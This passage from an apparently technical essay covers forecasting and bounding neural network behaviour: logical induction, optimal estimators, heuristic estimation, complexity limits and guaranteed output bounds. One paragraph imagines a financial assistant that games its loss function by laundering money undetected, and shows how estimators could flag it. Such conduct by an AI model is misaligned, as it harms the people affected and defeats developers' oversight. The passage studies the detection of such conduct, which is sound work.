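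| Check the sign of x₁ | 0 if negative, 0.648 if positive | 0% and 64.8% | 0.114 |
| Check the sign of x₁, then guess roughly | 0 if negative, 0.7 if positive | 0% and 64.8% | 0.115 |
| Do the forward pass | 0 or 1 | 0% and 100% | 0 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated without looking at any input. The third is not calibrated, because 0.7 is slightly too high, but gives much more useful credences. Ranking these two by calibration alone therefore puts them in the wrong order.

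Garrabrant and colleagues point out that forecasters can also improve their calibration by cheating. Suppose someone gave a credence of 0.8 to 100 statements, of which only 60 were true. If they now give 0.8 to another 100 statements that they know are true, their record at 0.8 becomes 160 out of 200, or 80%.

Conversely, a reasonable forecaster can have a very poor record. After 1,000 type B inputs, the engineers who had a credence of 0.2 that their network misbehaves on such inputs would have seen it misbehave on all of them or none. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an infinite version of this case, with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements. In each group, a single remote digit of π determines whether all the statements are true or all are false. A credence of one half in each statement is sensible for anyone who can't compute the digits, but the share of true statements so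 far keeps rising and falling forever, because each new group is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

The base-rate forecaster gives every input a probability of 0.324, but anyone who checks the sign of x₁ can pick out inputs for which this is far too high and others for which it is far too low. A better standard than calibration would rule out errors that someone with limited computing power could find in this way. Logical induction does this by letting such people bet against the forecaster's probabilities.

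### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that tries to predict what a slow search for proofs will eventually establish. The search, called a deductive process, is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ ..., where Dₙ contains everything established by day n. For a neural network, Dₙ could contain the results of all proofs and forward passes that take at most n steps.

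The reasoner's credence in a sentence φ on day n is a price, Pₙ(φ). On that day, anyone can buy or sell a share in φ for Pₙ(φ) dollars, and the share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day.

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n takes the prices up to and including that day and returns the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The standard considers only efficiently computable traders, which are those for which a program can write down the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

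For the small network with the input (1, 1), let H again be "the first hidden unit is larger than the second" and Z "the output is 0". Exactly one of them is true, but suppose the market prices each at 0.7. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.40. All four combinations of truth values count as possible until the deductive process establishes how H and Z are related.

| Combination | Trader's net worth |
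|---|---|
| H and Z both true | −$0.60 |
| Exactly one true | +$0.40 |
| Neither true | +$1.40 |

Once the process establishes the relation, only the middle row remains, and the trader is ahead by $0.40 even if nobody yet knows which sentence is true. If the market repeats this mistake for one input after another, and the trader always waits for the relation to be established before trading on the next input, the trader's net worth never falls below −$0.60 in any combination not yet ruled out, and it grows without limit.

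That is what exploitation means. Let a world be an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not". The worlds open on day n are those in which every sentence in Dₙ is true, which makes them similar to Hacking's open worlds. Write Tᵢ for the shares and cash the trader gains or gives up on day i, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the value of the total in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

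{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W open on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound excludes gamblers who double their stakes until they win, because their possible losses are unlimited. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

This standard is much weaker than forbidding any sure loss. A sure loss that happens once, or even a million times, doesn't count as exploitation unless the mistake goes on forever.

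### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market can meet this standard, even though there are infinitely many traders and each can react to the day's prices. Their proof describes an algorithm that works out what the traders would do and chooses prices at which they can't profit.

Suppose two traders respond to the price p of the sentence "the output on this input is positive", for an input with a positive x₁. One relies on the base rate and orders 2 × (0.324 − p) shares, where a negative number means selling. The other has noticed the sign of x₁ and orders 0.648 − p shares. Their orders add up to 1.296 − 3p, which is zero at p = 0.432. At that price, the first trader sells 0.216 shares to the second, so the market itself takes no risk.

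Over many such inputs, the second trader makes money and the first loses it. The algorithm gives traders budgets, so traders who have been right gain influence over the price. Here, the first trader's orders shrink as its losses accumulate, and the price moves toward 0.648.

With many sentences, the algorithm needs a whole list of prices that works at once. It treats all the traders as one combined trader and considers the rule

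new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered)),

which raises the price of whatever the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this type leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys a sentence only if it already costs $1 and sells one only if it already costs $0, so it can't make a profit in any world. The algorithm searches for a close approximation to such a list. On day n it allows the combined trader a gain of at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which adds up to less than $1 over all days.

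The theorem applies only if orders change continuously with prices, so the definition of a trader includes this condition. The small network shows why it is needed. Its output f(x, 0) is 0.4·x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The sentence "f(0.8 − p, 0) is positive", where p is the price of this sentence on day n, is therefore true exactly when p is below 0.8. A trader that could buy at every price below 0.8 and sell at every other price would always be right, and no price would balance the orders. Continuous traders have to reduce their orders gradually near 0.8, so there is a price at which they neither buy nor sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price of each sentence on its day approaches 0.8 so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.8 it is on. A similar problem could arise in practice, since an agent that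 reads web pages could read a forecast of its own behavior.

### What the prices approach

The main theorems describe the prices of any logical inductor as the number of days grows. For now, suppose the six-weight network uses exact arithmetic and there is an endless list of inputs. Let φₙ be the sentence "f gives a positive output on input number n".

The first theorem is convergence. For every sentence φ, the limit

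P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ)

exists. If the price of φ₁ kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.5, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top, gaining $0.20 each time without end.

The second is that the limiting prices P∞ are coherent. A finite calculation determines whether each φₙ is true, so its price must approach 1 or 0. This restores logical omniscience, but only after infinitely many days. It is also a weak result for sentences like these, because a reasoner who gives every sentence a credence of 0 until it is proved would reach the same limit.

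The third theorem, provability induction, is more surprising. Suppose a program can write down φₙ in a time that grows no faster than some power of n, and every φₙ is provable. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

A market prices the nth sentence, φₙ, on day n, which may be long before anyone can check it. If the proof of φₙ appears only on day 2ⁿ, the proof of φ₃₀ appears around day one billion. The prices must still approach 1 along the sequence. Otherwise, a trader could wait for a price below, say, $0.90, buy a share, hold it until the proof appears and it pays $1, and then repeat. The trader would earn at least $0.10 each round and never have more than about $1 at risk.

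For the small network, suppose input number n is (d, d), where d is a digit of π so remote that no efficient program can compute it by day n. The output is 0 whatever d is, so every φₙ is false and its price on day n approaches 0. The general reason is easy to see here, but the theorem also covers patterns that have no general proof. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but whose outputs can be confirmed only by running it. The prices for unconfirmed cases come to reflect the pattern in the confirmed ones.

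Similar results apply to relations between sentences. Suppose that for each n, exactly one of several sentences is true, such as "the network labels photograph n as a cat", "as a dog" or "as neither". The sum of their prices on day n then approaches 1 as n grows, even if nobody can yet tell which sentence is true.

The fourth theorem covers sequences with no pattern that an efficient method can find. Suppose input number n is now a pair (aₙ, bₙ), which someone has coded from remote digits of π so that the values are distributed like independent standard Gaussians. About 32.4% of the sentences φₙ are then true. To say that nothing else about them is predictable, take any weights wₙ between 0 and 1 that have an infinite sum and that an efficient method can compute, possibly using the market's prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such choice of weights,

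(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ) → p,

where tᵢ is 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. In other words, no efficient method can single out a part of the sequence where the sentences are true more or less often than p. The theorem states that Pₙ(φₙ) then approaches p, which here is 0.324.

So far, this is the same as the base-rate forecaster's credence. But suppose aₙ is easy to compute and only bₙ comes from remote digits. The output is positive when aₙ is positive and bₙ is less than half of aₙ. In a more general version of the theorem, the frequency can vary from one sentence to the next, and the prices have to follow it.

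| aₙ | What the price of φₙ on day n approaches |
|---|---|
| Negative | 0 |
| 1 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.841 |

A market that kept the price at 0.324 would still be calibrated. But a trader who bought a share whenever aₙ was close to 2 would gain an average of about $0.52 per share, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

Logical inductors also have a form of calibration that is hard to cheat. On any subsequence that an efficient method can select, the difference between the average price and the share of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. The difference converges to 0 if an efficient program can determine the outcome of each earlier prediction before the next one is due. Without such feedback, it can keep fluctuating, as it does for the growing groups of statements.

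### What this leaves open for one network

These theorems guarantee that the error in the prices eventually stays below any chosen size, but they don't limit how long that takes or how large the error can be on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that replacing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so a market could price "the agent deletes the database" at 0 for the first million days and still meet the standard.

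The assumption of an endless list of inputs is also unrealistic. If each input to the small network is a pair of 32-bit numbers, the list ends after 2⁶⁴ inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Any prices for a finite list of sentences are acceptable if the market improves later. Repeating the inputs forever doesn't help much. A trader with the complete table of outputs built in counts as efficiently computable, because the size of the table is fixed while n grows without limit. The theorems would therefore imply that prices eventually become correct, but for a reason that doesn't help anyone without the table.

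Feeding a network's outputs back in allows longer runs, but with fixed memory these also eventually repeat. A network with 2⁶⁴ possible states must return to an earlier state within 2⁶⁴ steps. A sequence of questions that keeps including new ones therefore needs growing networks or runs with growing memory.

For growing networks, the theorem's usefulness depends on what the sentences are about. If φₙ lists all the weights of network n along with one input, the time for a forward pass grows only as a modest power of the sentence's length. Some efficient traders can do that forward pass, so the prices must approach the correct 0 or 1. The theorem adds little in this case, because one can simply run the network. It is more useful for a question such as whether network n, with n input bits, gives a positive output on more than a third of its 2ⁿ inputs. Nobody can check all the inputs for large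 n, but the prices would still have to reflect any pattern across the family that an efficient method could find.

A developer usually wants to know about one member of such a family, but the theorems guarantee nothing about any one member or any one day. They also don't penalize a price near 0 for a failure that occurs on only one prompt, because a trader who bought that share would gain at most $1, and only once. Yet developers are often most worried about single failures of this type.

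The algorithm is also far too slow to use. The published version finds prices by brute force, testing each candidate list of prices against every combination of truth values for the sentences in question. With 100 sentences, that means about 10³⁰ combinations per candidate. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that it doesn't select which questions to work on, so it would not help a developer choose which run to do next.

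The algorithm is valuable mainly as evidence that the standard is a good one. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning about logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit, but it turned out to have ten more. The many good consequences of a single requirement strongly suggest that it captures something important, even if nobody will ever run the algorithm on a real network.

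### Comparing an estimator with its rivals

Another approach is to judge an estimator by its average error on a known distribution of questions, without using a market. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) starts from a Bayesian reasoner with limited computing power, who treats the answer to a problem they can't solve exactly as a random variable. That answer should therefore have an expected value. Kosoy makes this precise using average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are on typical inputs instead of the worst ones.

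Roughly, an estimator that runs in polynomial time is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably smaller average squared error. If P and Q are two such estimators of a quantity g, the requirement on P is that for every Q,

average of (P(x) − g(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − g(x))² + δ,

where δ shrinks toward zero as the problems get larger.

In the table of forecasters, meeting this standard means having the smallest possible penalty. The base-rate forecaster, with a penalty of 0.219, fails because checking the sign of x₁ reduces the penalty to 0.114. The forecaster who checks the sign also fails, because a forward pass takes little computation and has a penalty of 0. For a single output, the estimator must therefore run the forward pass or use an equally accurate method. For the frequency of an output over an enormous number of inputs, there may be no efficient exact method,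 so the best estimate can be an intermediate value.

Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist in some cases and that they behave in many ways like ordinary probabilities. The standard averages over a distribution, so it doesn't require a long sequence of days. But "polynomial time" is meaningful only for problems of growing size, so the standard, like logical induction, applies to a family of networks. It also permits a large error on one unusual network if such networks are rare enough in the distribution, and trained networks are very unusual among networks with random weights.

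Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer's theory of bounded inductive rationality sets a standard for choices instead of credences. An agent faces one decision after another, such as whether to accept a bet on a remote digit of π. Efficiently computable hypotheses each select an option and predict its reward. Roughly, a rational agent must keep testing hypotheses that predict more reward than it expects to get, and follow those whose choices earn at least the predicted reward.

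A developer's hypothesis could be "release any agent whose credence of harm is below 0.01, and gain 9 on average". Testing it means releasing some agents and counting the results. This is reasonable when each mistake is small and there will be many more decisions, but less so if a single failure could end the business. The theory would still help with lower-stakes choices, such as which of several tests to run on each new model.

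### Errors an estimator can't predict

Logical induction gives influence to traders who have been right before, even if no one understands why they were right. If a network has returned 1 on every input so far, traders who bet on 1 will be the richest, and the price of a bet that the next output is 1 will be high. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) contrast this with their own aim of estimating a quantity by deduction from arguments about it. They write G(Y | Π) for an estimator's value for a quantity Y, given a set of arguments Π.

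One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate for each is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises this to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

The standard they propose is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could, it should already have corrected them. A first version, which they call iterated estimation, requires that

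G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever the arguments in Π′ are all included in Π. An estimator's best guess about what it will estimate after considering more arguments must equal its present estimate.

In the small network, let Y be the number of positive outputs on 20 Gaussian inputs. Before any forward pass, the estimate is 20 × 0.324 = 6.48. After the first forward pass, it will be 7.15 if the output is positive and 6.15 if it isn't. The average of these, weighted by 0.324 and 0.676, is again 6.48. Someone who started with an estimate of 8 but planned to use 0.324 for every remaining input would know in advance that the first forward pass was going to lower their estimate. Logical inductors have a similar property in the limit, since their price for φₙ on day n approaches their expected value on day n for its price on a later day.

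The second version, error orthogonality, is often stricter. It requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

for all quantities X and Y, whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are included in Π. The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of something else based on arguments already considered. If the two were correlated, the estimator could use the second to correct the first. Suppose someone knows the sign of x₁ but still gives a credence of 0.324 that the output is positive. Counting a positive output as 1 and any other as 0, the output exceeds their credence by 0.324 on average when x₁ is positive and falls short by 0.324 when it is negative. They are calibrated, but a fact they already have predicts their errors.

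Both versions involve an estimator's estimates of its own estimates, which creates two difficulties. First, an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation without improving its other estimates, by checking for expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′) whenever it found one. Second, the equations are hard to use in designing an estimator, because even the simplest ones include the estimator's own code.

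Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the estimator's own expectations with averages over a known distribution of quantities Y. An estimator g is X-accurate if

E[(Y − g(Y))·X] = 0,

where X is some other number that is easy to compute from the description of Y. This is equivalent to requiring that adding a multiple of X to the estimate can't reduce the average squared error. If X is always 1, the condition is that the errors average out to zero. If X is the estimate itself, the estimator is self-accurate, and multiplying all its estimates by a constant can't improve them.

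Second-order propagation was not self-accurate on the networks in ARC's estimation contest, since multiplying its final estimates by 0.992 made them much better. Self-accuracy is also a practical test, because anyone can measure the correlation between an estimator's errors and its estimates on newly generated networks without knowing how the estimator works.

It proved much harder to construct estimators that are accurate by design. Christiano and colleagues studied the average product of several jointly Gaussian quantities with means of 0. For four quantities, this average is

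E[ABCD] = κ(A, B)·κ(C, D) + κ(A, C)·κ(B, D) + κ(A, D)·κ(B, C),

with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs. For 20 quantities, there are 654,729,075 terms. Suppose one argument adds up some of the terms and another adds up a different but overlapping selection. Simply adding the two results would count the overlap twice. To combine them accurately as a weighted sum, the estimator needs to know how many terms they share, and Christiano and colleagues prove that finding this number is computationally intractable in general. They conjecture that no other accurate way of combining them would be tractable either.

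Christiano and colleagues ran into a different problem with the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Three simple estimates of the permanent use the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all entries. Linear regression combines them accurately, but it can return a negative estimate for a matrix without negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the third avoids this and is well justified by the presumption of independence, but the result isn't accurate. Christiano and colleagues found no natural estimator that was accurate and also never negative for such matrices.

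They consider the choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation. For the small network, a constant credence of 0.324 has an average error of zero over Gaussian inputs, but it is too high for every input whose two numbers are equal. This is again the problem of choosing a reference class, and a standard that depends on that choice can't settle it. They conclude that accuracy can't adequately replace the first two conditions, and that they have no formal version of the principle that satisfies them.

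Someone who selects an estimator's arguments could mislead it even if its errors are unpredictable. Suppose that six of the 20 inputs give a positive output, and a salesperson who wants the count to look high shows the estimator only those six forward passes. Its estimate rises from 6.48 to 6 + 14 × 0.324 = 10.5. Iterated estimation doesn't prevent this, because the salesperson chose the arguments after seeing the results. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should have to detect such a selection. They mention surprise accounting as an alternative, which counts each computation in an argument against it and so favors short explanations over long lists of convenient cases.

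They think a good estimator would be worth the effort because it could show whether a network behaves well for the usual reason. Suppose a financial assistant has a low loss in training, where the loss measures how badly it does its job. Someone finds a set of arguments Π that explains this, so the estimated average loss given Π is also low. On a new input, the actual loss is again low, but the estimated loss given Π is high. The arguments that explained the assistant's good behavior in training therefore don't explain it here. The assistant may have found a way to launder money that the loss function doesn't detect, so the developer has a reason to examine an output that would have passed an ordinary test.

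ARC's matching sampling principle uses the simpler standard of whether an estimator does at least as well as sampling. Anyone can check this on networks small enough for a long sampling run to give nearly exact answers, without deciding how an ideal reasoner would combine arguments. But the comparison measures average error, so an estimator could pass while making errors that were predictable from the information it had.

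## Limits set by computational complexity

A long sampling run gives nearly exact answers for a small network, but for many questions about larger networks, nobody can produce a correct answer to check an estimate against. Some calculations are slow but can be finished, such as Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion forward passes. A calculation is infeasible if a known method would eventually finish but needs more time or memory than anyone will have, as with running a language model on all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A type of question is undecidable if no method answers every case correctly, even with unlimited time.

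An infeasible calculation can become easy when someone finds a better method. Nobody could run the six-weight network on all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1, but a short argument showed that its output for these inputs never exceeds 1. Complexity theory studies when such methods can exist.

### Finding one input that gives an output

For any input, each rectifier in a network is either on (it receives a positive number) or off. If we fix which rectifiers are on, the network reduces to a single weighted sum, and a standard method called linear programming quickly determines whether any input with that pattern gives a particular output. The problem is hard because there can be so many patterns. The six-weight network has three rectifiers, so it has eight conceivable patterns, of which only five occur. The eight-layer networks from ARC's contest have 2,048 rectifiers and about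 10⁶¹⁶ conceivable patterns.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input and output meeting given linear conditions is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is an input, which can be checked with a forward pass. Because the problem is NP-complete, a method that solved it quickly for every network would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

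Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. In a simplified version of the construction, we write 1 for true and 0 for false and compute

s = a + b + (1 − c) and r = 1 − ReLU(1 − s).

The sum s counts the true parts of the clause. If at least one part is true, the rectifier returns 0 and r is 1. Only a = 0, b = 0, c = 1 makes s equal to 0, and then r is 0. A network that adds up r over m clauses can therefore total m only if the puzzle has a solution.

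The network also needs a check that each input is 0 or 1, because a fractional input such as 0.5 could produce the required output without representing a truth assignment. For x between 0 and 1, the sum ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1, so we can require that value for every input. The whole construction takes a few ReLUs per clause and per variable. A fast method for deciding whether a network can produce a given output would therefore also solve satisfiability problems quickly.

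### Counting the inputs

Computing the exact frequency of an output is harder still, because it requires counting all the inputs that produce it. Counting can be hard even when finding one example is trivial. For example, setting every variable to true satisfies any list of conditions like "a or b" and "b or c", where each condition joins two variables with "or" and none is negated. Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy this pair, but Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the solutions for long lists is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

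A rough frequency is much easier to get if the allowed error is absolute, because sampling can then estimate it for any network. Estimating the frequency to within a factor of two is much harder, because the estimate must be zero exactly when no input gives the output. Computing it would therefore answer the NP-complete question of whether any input gives that output, which is a reason to doubt that any method handles rare outputs well in every network.

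Valiant also conjectured that the permanent of a matrix, which Christiano and colleagues used to test estimators, has no efficient formula in additions and multiplications. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of this by one of its Claude models. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that software has checked the proof but that, according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician has. If the proof holds up, this will be a rare hardness claim that has been proved instead of assumed. The result would not settle whether P equals NP, or rule out faster methods that work on the individual bits of the matrix entries.

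### A hardness assumption that failed

NP-completeness doesn't determine how long the search for a solution must take. Since 1999, many researchers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of εn, for some fixed ε above zero. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. The algorithms even count the solutions, in a time of

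2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The factor multiplying n approaches zero very slowly as n grows. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.32 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables.

OpenAI announced on October 26 that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It had a machine-checked proof but no outside review, and the three specialists who agreed to examine the result said their involvement did not certify it, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. By November, other researchers were building on the result. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends it from 3-SAT to a general model of search. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the preprints "claim to refute" the hypothesis.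 An error is unlikely, since there are two separate algorithms and both have machine-checked proofs.

Neither algorithm is of any practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates how large a puzzle must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. For puzzles with as many clauses as variables, the answer is about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, or 2⁴²⁰ after his improvements. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. (His paper is a single-author preprint that he wrote with Claude models, so the exact figures need checking, but they would have to be wrong by an absurd margin to matter for a real network.)

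Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent from n to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99. They show that many of the old conclusions still hold with slightly smaller exponents. The questions that were infeasible to answer when checking a network are as infeasible as before. But a claim assumed in hundreds of papers was false, which is a reason not to be fully confident in other hardness assumptions.

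### Runs that may never end

Questions about a network's behavior can be undecidable only if the network has unlimited memory. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a fixed network that feeds its outputs back in can carry out any computation if its arithmetic is exact, because one exact number can store any amount of data. For example, an activation of 0.1101 holds four digits. Dividing it by ten and adding 0.1 puts another 1 in front, and multiplying the result by ten moves that 1 to the left of the decimal point, where it can be read.

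Alan Turing's 1936 argument then applies. Suppose a program could always determine, from a network's weights and first input, whether the network will ever output a 1. Someone could build a network that runs this program on the network's own weights and first input, and outputs a 1 exactly when the program's answer is "never". The answer would be wrong for that network, so no such program exists.

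Real networks have finite memory, so their runs eventually repeat, which makes questions about a whole run decidable. Answering them is still infeasible, because a language model that always picks its most probable token and sees only the latest 1,000 tokens could take up to about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ steps to repeat. An agent that writes notes to a disk has more memory, but still a finite amount. A question with a deadline, such as whether the agent deletes the database within a million steps, can be answered by running the agent for at most that many steps.

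### From every network to one network

The results on NP-completeness and undecidability concern methods that must work for every network. They do not apply to a single question about one particular network, because that question has a fixed answer, and a program that prints the answer solves it instantly. People may not know which answer the program should print, but complexity theory does not measure that uncertainty.

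The networks in the 3-SAT hardness proof are also unusual because they were built to encode puzzles, while training usually produces weights for some other purpose. In the same paper, Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 rectifiers and hence about 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. Their method could rule out large groups of patterns at once, so it left most of them unexamined. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast between computing exact averages and finding good approximations for wide random networks.

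Trained networks may still be hard to analyze. Training might produce weights that are harder to analyze than random ones, and a network can learn or be built to compute a function designed to resist analysis.

### Does any input give all zeros?

A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. A neural network can compute any hash function, because hash functions can be built from logic gates and ReLU units can reproduce these gates (for bits a and b, "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1)). Suppose we have the weights of a network that turns a 128-bit input into a 128-bit hash. We can run the network on one input in a fraction of a second, and we want to know whether any input gives 128 zeros.

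There are 2¹²⁸ inputs. If each output were an independent random draw, each input would have a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ of giving all zeros, and the chance that at least one does would be

1 − (1 − 2⁻¹²⁸)^(2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

The expected number of such inputs is one. The chance of none is 0.37, the chance of exactly one is also 0.37, and the chance of two or more is 0.26.

Checking every input would settle the matter, but at 10¹⁸ inputs a second it would take about 10¹³ years, roughly 800 times the age of the universe. A partial search hardly helps. The credence falls by only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ after 2⁶⁴ failures, and it is still 0.39 after half of all the inputs have failed.

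A credence of 0.63 that some input gives all zeros is good for someone who knows the function only as a well-designed hash. They could test it on scaled-down versions with 20-bit inputs and outputs, where a computer can quickly try all of the roughly one million inputs. Across many versions with different built-in constants, about 63% should have an input that gives all zeros. If no efficient method can predict which versions do, nobody with limited computing power could profit by betting against 0.63, which is the kind of test used in logical induction.

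The right credence that a given output occurs depends on what the reader knows about the network. A reader who studies the weights and notices that every step is reversible, as in the encryption standard AES with a known key, should have a credence of 1, because different inputs then always give different outputs, so all 2¹²⁸ outputs occur. This reader can also find the input by running the steps backward. A reader who has a credence of 0.05 that the function is reversible, and a credence of 0.63 that the output occurs if it isn't, should have an overall credence of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.63 = 0.65.

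The credence also depends on where the target came from. If a friend hashes an input of their own and asks about the result instead of all zeros, the friend's credence is 1. Someone who thinks the friend picked the target at random should stay at 0.63. Both know the same function, and the only difference is that the friend has seen the calculation that produced the target.

An outsider can reasonably hold a credence of 0.63, even if a shortcut exists, because they know of no structure that bears on the question. If someone discovers a shortcut tomorrow and finds an input, the right credence becomes 1, but 0.63 is still reasonable today. The belief that no one will improve on a credence near 0.63 for the next century, however, assumes that no one will find a shortcut.

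### How safe the assumption is

Nobody has proved that any hash function is hard to invert. For hash functions of growing size, such a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. People usually believe that hash functions are hard to invert because capable people have tried to invert them and failed. In 2026, AI systems began to try as well.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on lattice-based cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that a panel of outside researchers reviewed the attack and estimated that using it against today's systems would take at least 10^301 quantum operations. The panel also said it was reasonable to expect improvements. In July, Anthropic had reported that a Claude model found a better attack on a weakened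 version of AES, but that attack did not affect the full version.

Hash functions differ from the systems in the November attack. The mathematical problems behind two lattice standards have extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards efficient, and Anthropic said that its result lowered its long-term confidence in such structure. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake took the result as support for designs that rely on hashes alone. The refutation of the 3-SAT hypothesis doesn't threaten hashes either. A hash with 50,000 gates gives a 3-SAT problem with perhaps 150,000 clauses, and the new algorithms offer no advantage at that size. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), one of the refutation's reviewers asked OpenAI about encryption, and the company had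 checked and was reasonably confident that nothing broke.

Hashes still can't be called safe. On December 2, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the statement didn't name the systems, although the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. None of these reports describes an attack on a standard hash function. A credence of 0.99 that nobody can invert a particular hash today may be sensible, but the claim is mathematically unproved, and the year's results are a reason to be somewhat less confident that it will hold over the coming decades.

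### Bounds with a guarantee

A proof can give an interval that is certain to contain the answer, which no credence does. For example, if both inputs to the six-weight network are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, we can bound how often the output is positive by dividing the square of possible inputs into smaller squares. Using the formulas, we can show that the output is positive everywhere in some squares and 0 everywhere in others, while the rest remain undecided. The total area of the positive squares, as a fraction of the whole, gives a lower bound, and adding the undecided squares gives an upper bound.

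| Side of each square | Undecided squares | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| ½ | 2 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| ¼ | 4 | 0.281 | 0.344 |

The exact answer is 0.3125. Halving the side length of the squares halves the gap but doubles the number of undecided squares, so a tighter bound needs a longer proof. This growth is manageable with two inputs, but with 256 inputs each halving could multiply the number of undecided boxes by about 2²⁵⁵.

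Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, divide the input space of a rectifier network into pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive rectifiers that occurs. On each piece, the network is a single weighted sum. If the input density is piecewise polynomial on a bounded region, they can compute the exact output distribution by integrating the density over the pieces. For other densities, they use polynomials that lie just above and just below the true density. For networks with other activation functions, such as tanh, they bound each function above and below with chains of straight segments. The resulting bounds on the output distribution converge to the true distribution as the number of segments grows.

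They tested the method on small networks for standard datasets, including a network that sorts irises by sepal size. Estimates from sampling many inputs sometimes fell outside the guaranteed bounds, so those estimates were certainly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. But the number of pieces can grow as fast as the network's width raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of layers. In TU Wien Informatics' *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2025), Kapla says a system like ChatGPT is "much too complex for this method". The guarantee also covers only the stated range and distribution of inputs, which remain empirical assumptions.

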